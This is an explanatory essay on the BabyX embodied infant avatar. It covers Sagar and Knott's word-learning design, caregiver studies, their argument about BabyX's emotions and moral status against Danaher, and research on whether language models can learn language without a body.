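Sagar wanted people to be able to teach BabyX as they would a real child. He told Computer Graphics World, a trade magazine, that his group was studying caregivers with children aged 6 to 18 months, when children learn new words and play games such as peekaboo. According to EMBS, a professional society for biomedical engineers, BabyX could read a word that a user held up to it. In its introduction to an interview with Sagar, the society said BabyX learned from users through association, conditioning and reinforcement.

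A related patent application, *Memory in Embodied Agents* (2022), gives a more detailed design for learning words in real time. A neural network converts speech into a numerical code for each word, and a self-organising map, a network that groups similar inputs together, learns these codes. Other maps learn what the agent sees and touches. The visual input can be as small as 28 by 28 pixels, taken from the part of the scene the agent is looking at.

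A higher-level map then links whatever is active in the lower maps at the same time. If the agent sees a dog while hearing "dog", the link works in both directions afterwards. The word is grounded in a fairly literal sense, because hearing it can bring back the image of the dog, the sound of its bark and the emotion the agent felt when it first met one.

The agent stores only some of what it perceives. It can select experiences that are new or emotional, or that the user signals as worth learning, and a user interface controls which senses can contribute. Caza and Knott's word-learning network had a harder task because it had to discover that someone talking was a good cue for learning.

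Users can also add memories directly. An agent given a prepared set of pictures, names and barks could become an expert on dog breeds without encountering a dog at runtime. This is useful for a commercial product, but it complicates claims about infant learning. To show that BabyX learned a word from a caregiver, researchers would need to know what was already in its memory.

Sagar, Knott and Takac suggest that the agent could learn sentences by experiencing an event, storing it in working memory and then hearing someone describe it. It would learn to associate the structure of the event with that of the utterance. This would use the Otago sentence network's method with a live teacher, but the patent application describes the idea only briefly and includes no training results.

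### How caregivers respond to BabyX

Since then, the main experiments with BabyX have been about the adults who interact with it. In May 2024, the University of Auckland announced a study by the developmental psychologist Annette Henderson, the research fellow Florian Bednarski and their colleagues (*Digital infant in world-first psychology research*, 2024). They sought 80 parents or other primary caregivers of children aged 12 to 36 months to play digital games, such as puzzles, with BabyX while the researchers recorded them.

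Psychologists knew that babies respond to subtle changes in where caregivers look and how they speak. They knew much less about how babies' behaviour affects caregivers, because an experimenter cannot tell a baby to smile less or look away more often. With BabyX, the experimenter can change one of its behaviours and see how adults react. The university called this BabyX's first research use, although Sagar's team had already compared its turn-taking with that of real infants.

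The researchers presented early work at the Association for Psychological Science convention in May 2025. Henderson (2025) described the first studies of this kind in *Uncovering How Infants' Communicative Signals Shape Caregivers' Responsiveness with Baby-X*. In *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement Between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation*, Bednarski (2025) reported that caregivers adjusted their behaviour in response to BabyX's communicative cues.

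That is encouraging for teaching BabyX language through joint attention, which depends on adults responding to it somewhat as they would to a child. But these studies test how the adults behave, not whether BabyX learns any language from them.

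## What the work claims about language learned with and without a body

Sagar and Knott claim that infants learn language through perception and action, and Knott adds that syntax reflects the order in which people perceive and act. They do not argue that a model trained only on text cannot understand language. It is a separate claim that a model without such experience lacks meaning, or lacks some ability with language that people have.

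The separate claim doesn't follow from the other two. Infants might learn through their bodies something that a different kind of learner could learn another way. If Knott is right that sentences follow the order of attention and movement, written sentences follow it too, so a model could pick up traces of that order from text without ever looking at a cup or grabbing one.

### What Sagar and Knott have said

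Many researchers hold that language is closely related to perception and movement. Knott describes his own version of this view as "particularly strong" in *Research Interests*, an undated summary of his work. He was more tentative in a 2010 conference paper, *A sensorimotor characterisation of syntax, and its implications for models of language evolution*, where he considered it possible that language is more strongly grounded in perception and movement than people normally assume. Both texts are about human language.

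Knott does not seem to have published a view on whether large language models understand what they write. He has written about policy for these models, arguing in 2023 with a group of other AI researchers that companies should have to provide a reliable way to detect a generative model's output before releasing the model. That argument is not about grounding, and his theory of syntax does not commit him to a position on what the models understand.

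In Techopedia's *What This Leading Scientist Says We Should Know About Humanized AI*, an interview that Soul Machines dates to 10 November 2023, the interviewer asked Sagar whether language models would matter in the long run or were only a bridging technology. Sagar called them "very significant" and "a component of cognition". He said they work with relationships between words, which structure a lot of thought, but don't do visual perception or emotional processing. Babies, he said, find out that things are heavy or hot by interacting with them, and caregivers teach them the labels along the way.

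Sagar and Knott claim that language models are incomplete, not that they are meaningless. Sagar said that a large language model embodies human knowledge, though at the level of relations between symbols. He expected future systems to combine many components behind a single humanlike character. His company, Soul Machines, took the same approach with its commercial avatars, called Digital People. According to the company's *Biological AI*, they work with any language model.

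Sagar's keynote at the 2024 SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference may have gone further. *SIGGRAPH 2024 Keynote*, an attendee's blog post for Silverton Consulting, says its main theme was that AI needs a body to achieve a true breakthrough. The wording is the attendee's, and the post's reason is that people find it easier to interact with something humanlike. This argument is about interfaces and could be true even if a model without a body understood language perfectly well. The official abstract, in SIGGRAPH's *Keynote Presentations*, links a character's inner life to its body but does not mention language models.

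In Lee's *An Interview with Dr. Mark Sagar*, Sagar says he wanted BabyX to have "primary experiences" like a person's, so that it could see, hear and learn language from the beginning. But in his strongest statement about the limits of AI, he says he does not believe a digital model would ever have more than an abstract idea of human suffering without having a human life. If he is right, BabyX's simulated body is not enough either, at least for understanding suffering.

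### BabyX's emotions and a scripted avatar

Sagar and Knott have argued that a system's inner workings can matter as well as its behaviour, but they were writing about emotions rather than language. In a paper published online in 2021, they asked whether it would be wrong to mistreat BabyX, for instance by being deliberately mean to it. They answered that users might carry the habit over to real babies, and they also made an argument about BabyX itself, in reply to the philosopher John Danaher.

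Danaher calls his position ethical behaviourism. He holds that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a person or an animal, people should give it the same moral status. He accepts that the ultimate basis of moral status is probably sentience, the capacity to feel things. But nobody can observe another being's feelings, he argues, so people have to go by how it behaves.

He counts brain activity as a kind of behaviour, but doubts that anyone knows enough about how it relates to sentience for it to be much help. He therefore dismisses the objection that a robot might be faking its emotions. If no one can distinguish the robot's behaviour from that of a being with feelings, he thinks anyone who accuses it of faking must be relying on a poor understanding of how brains produce feelings.

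Sagar and Knott thought their own company's "Level 2 Person", a stripped-down version of its Digital People, was an example of faking. It runs on a large set of if–then rules. A human author defines the situations that can arise in a conversation and writes a reply for each kind of thing the user might say. The avatar also classifies the user's mood from their words, voice and face, then uses another set of rules to choose an emotional response, such as "if user is angry, be worried".

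Users often bonded with this avatar or worried that they had hurt its feelings. By Danaher's standard, it would probably deserve a small degree of moral status, but Sagar and Knott thought it obviously deserved none.

Jilles Smids, another critic of Danaher, had argued that such avatars could be discounted because the best explanation for their emotional behaviour is that their designers wanted them to have it. But BabyX's designers also wanted it to behave emotionally, so this argument would count against BabyX too. Sagar and Knott instead compared the algorithms.

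BabyX's emotions also start from simple rules. Six circuits, for approach or interest, joy, fear, anger, distress and startle, connect what it senses to what it does. For example, speech with a certain pitch and timbre triggers the interest circuit, and BabyX smiles. The circuits also release simulated neurochemicals. Fear and anger raise cortisol, which speeds up BabyX's heart and breathing, and norepinephrine, which makes its movements more sudden and jerky. The circuits inhibit one another, so BabyX can switch abruptly between emotions, as real babies do.

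A higher level combines these states with thoughts and actions. Sulking is anger with a tendency to withhold action, nostalgia is joy while recalling a past event, and confusion is distress while unsure about something, such as what will happen next.

Sagar and Knott found five differences that they considered morally relevant:

| | BabyX | Level 2 Person |
|---|---|---|
| Body | simulated senses and neurochemicals contribute to emotions | the animated body plays no part in emotions |
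| Internal state | eight neurochemical levels and a cognitive state, which change continuously | a set of conversational situations, which change in discrete steps |
| Goals | interact with emotions and influence actions | none |
| Learning | can associate an emotion with anything it encounters | does not learn from its interactions |
| Attention to its own emotions | can notice an emotion and form a statement such as "I like dogs" | none |

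They did not conclude that BabyX has feelings. Its brain model was far simpler than a mouse's, and they thought it safe to assume that BabyX was not yet a moral patient, a being whose treatment matters for its own sake. But it might become one as they made the model more realistic, so they recommended an ethics committee to reassess it from time to time. In the 2024 keynote, according to Silverton Consulting, Sagar mentioned ethical issues with giving BabyX a permanent long-term memory. The developers had kept its memory temporary and limited.

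The two avatars are a good test case because their developers know exactly how each one works. But Danaher could reply that knowing a whole algorithm doesn't tell anyone which parts, if any, produce feelings. Sagar and Knott's choice of features relies on theories of emotion, especially the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's, which traces feelings to evolutionarily old brain circuits that regulate the body. Someone who doubts that a number labelled "cortisol" brings a program any closer to stress will find the table less persuasive.

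The argument is about emotion and moral status. To apply it to understanding language, someone would have to identify the mechanisms that understanding requires, then show that language models don't have them. The comparison with the Level 2 Person, which is a set of rules that an author wrote by hand, wouldn't help much, because a language model has a rich internal state that it acquired by learning. Sagar and Knott counted both the rich internal state and the learning among the features in BabyX's favour.

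### What models can learn from text

A strong version of the claim about ability no longer holds. Language models write fluently in many languages and can explain what will probably happen to a cup that falls on a stone floor. Most leading models now also accept images, but text-only models were fluent before that became common. None of them needed a body or the ordered concepts that the Otago sentence network received, though people with bodies wrote most of the text they learned from.

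The evidence on what individual words mean to people is more favourable to embodiment. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two existing sets of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words on properties such as how emotional or familiar they were. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced the thing a word stands for through each sense and through actions with each part of the body. A cup, for example, involves sight, touch and the hands.

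The models' ratings were closest to people's on properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, less close on sensory properties, and least close on bodily action. Models that had also learned from images gave visual ratings closer to people's.

Someone who believes in grounding would predict roughly this result, and the models did worst on action, which is central to Knott's theory. But a model can use "grab" correctly in a sentence even if it doesn't rate the hand's involvement as people do. Xu and colleagues tested the content of concepts rather than syntax, so their results neither support nor undermine Knott's account of sentence structure. The models they tested are older than today's, and adding images helped even though none of the models had a body.

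### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

The fluency of large models doesn't settle how children learn, because the models need far more text. Meta trained Llama 3, a text-only model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was therefore trained on roughly a hundred thousand times as much language.

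Partly for this reason, Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, consider many popular language models implausible as models of human thinking. They want researchers to use models that learn in a plausible way from no more text than a person could encounter in a lifetime.

Researchers have done something like this since 2023 in a competition called BabyLM. They train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, from sources that include speech to children, subtitles and simple books. The tests include pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the first year, the winning models outperformed some trained on trillions of words. Much of grammar can therefore be learned from a realistic number of words, without perception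 or action.

In 2024, the organisers added a version in which half of the words came with images. None of the entries beat the organisers' own baseline models, which is some evidence that simply adding pictures doesn't make language easier to learn. It isn't strong evidence against embodiment, since captioned pictures are very different from a caregiver naming the cup an infant is reaching for.

BabyLM models also differ from children in how they encounter language. Many of them train on the same text repeatedly, and much of it is written language that no toddler would hear. For *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), Francesca Padovani and colleagues trained a small model only on dialogue, which is closer to what children hear. It did worse than other models on most of the standard BabyLM tests, but was good at distinguishing the real next turn of a conversation from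 a wrong one. What a model learns depends on the kind of language it gets as well as the amount, and conversation seems to teach something about conversing that the standard tests don't measure.

Real conversations with children are scarce, so some researchers have used artificial ones. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compares real speech with TinyDialogues, a collection that GPT-4 wrote for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The vocabulary was fairly similar, but the sentences differed. Between 31% and 46% of real utterances were fragments, such as hesitations and unfinished turns, compared with less than 5% in the artificial dialogues for children of 5 and over. Complex utterances, with at least two predicates, made up 51% to 83% of the artificial speech and 9% to 27% of the real speech.

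A model trained on TinyDialogues therefore gets much tidier input than a child does. If it learns grammar well, that is little evidence about whether a child could do the same from ordinary talk. However, this mismatch can be reduced without giving the model a body. In a pilot study, Bunzeck and Padovani also fine-tuned a small language model on material from real dialogues, and its output came close to the statistical patterns of natural speech.

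### Learning from a child's point of view

Head-mounted cameras offer a more direct way to study grounding because they record roughly what an infant sees while people are talking. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published the best-known study of this kind in 2024. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of one child's waking life between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said nearby.

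Vong and colleagues trained a neural network to match video frames with words spoken at about the same time. They tested it by giving it a word and four pictures, one of which matched the word. Over 22 words such as "ball" and "car", it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A much larger model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right frames, their network's accuracy fell to about chance.

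This supports the idea that infants can learn words by connecting them to what they see. It also shows how much a network can learn by simple association, since Vong's, unlike Caza and Knott's word-learning network, had no mechanism for choosing good moments to learn. But Vong's network was given transcripts instead of raw speech, and it was tested on names for things, not verbs or sentences. The EgoBabyVLM Challenge has since made infants' head-camera video a shared test for models that combine vision and language.

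Vong's network learned from video from a camera that a child wore. The child turned towards interesting things, picked them up and brought them close, often while an adult was talking about them. The network benefited from those choices without making any of its own, so its success doesn't show whether a learner without a body could have found such useful examples for itself.
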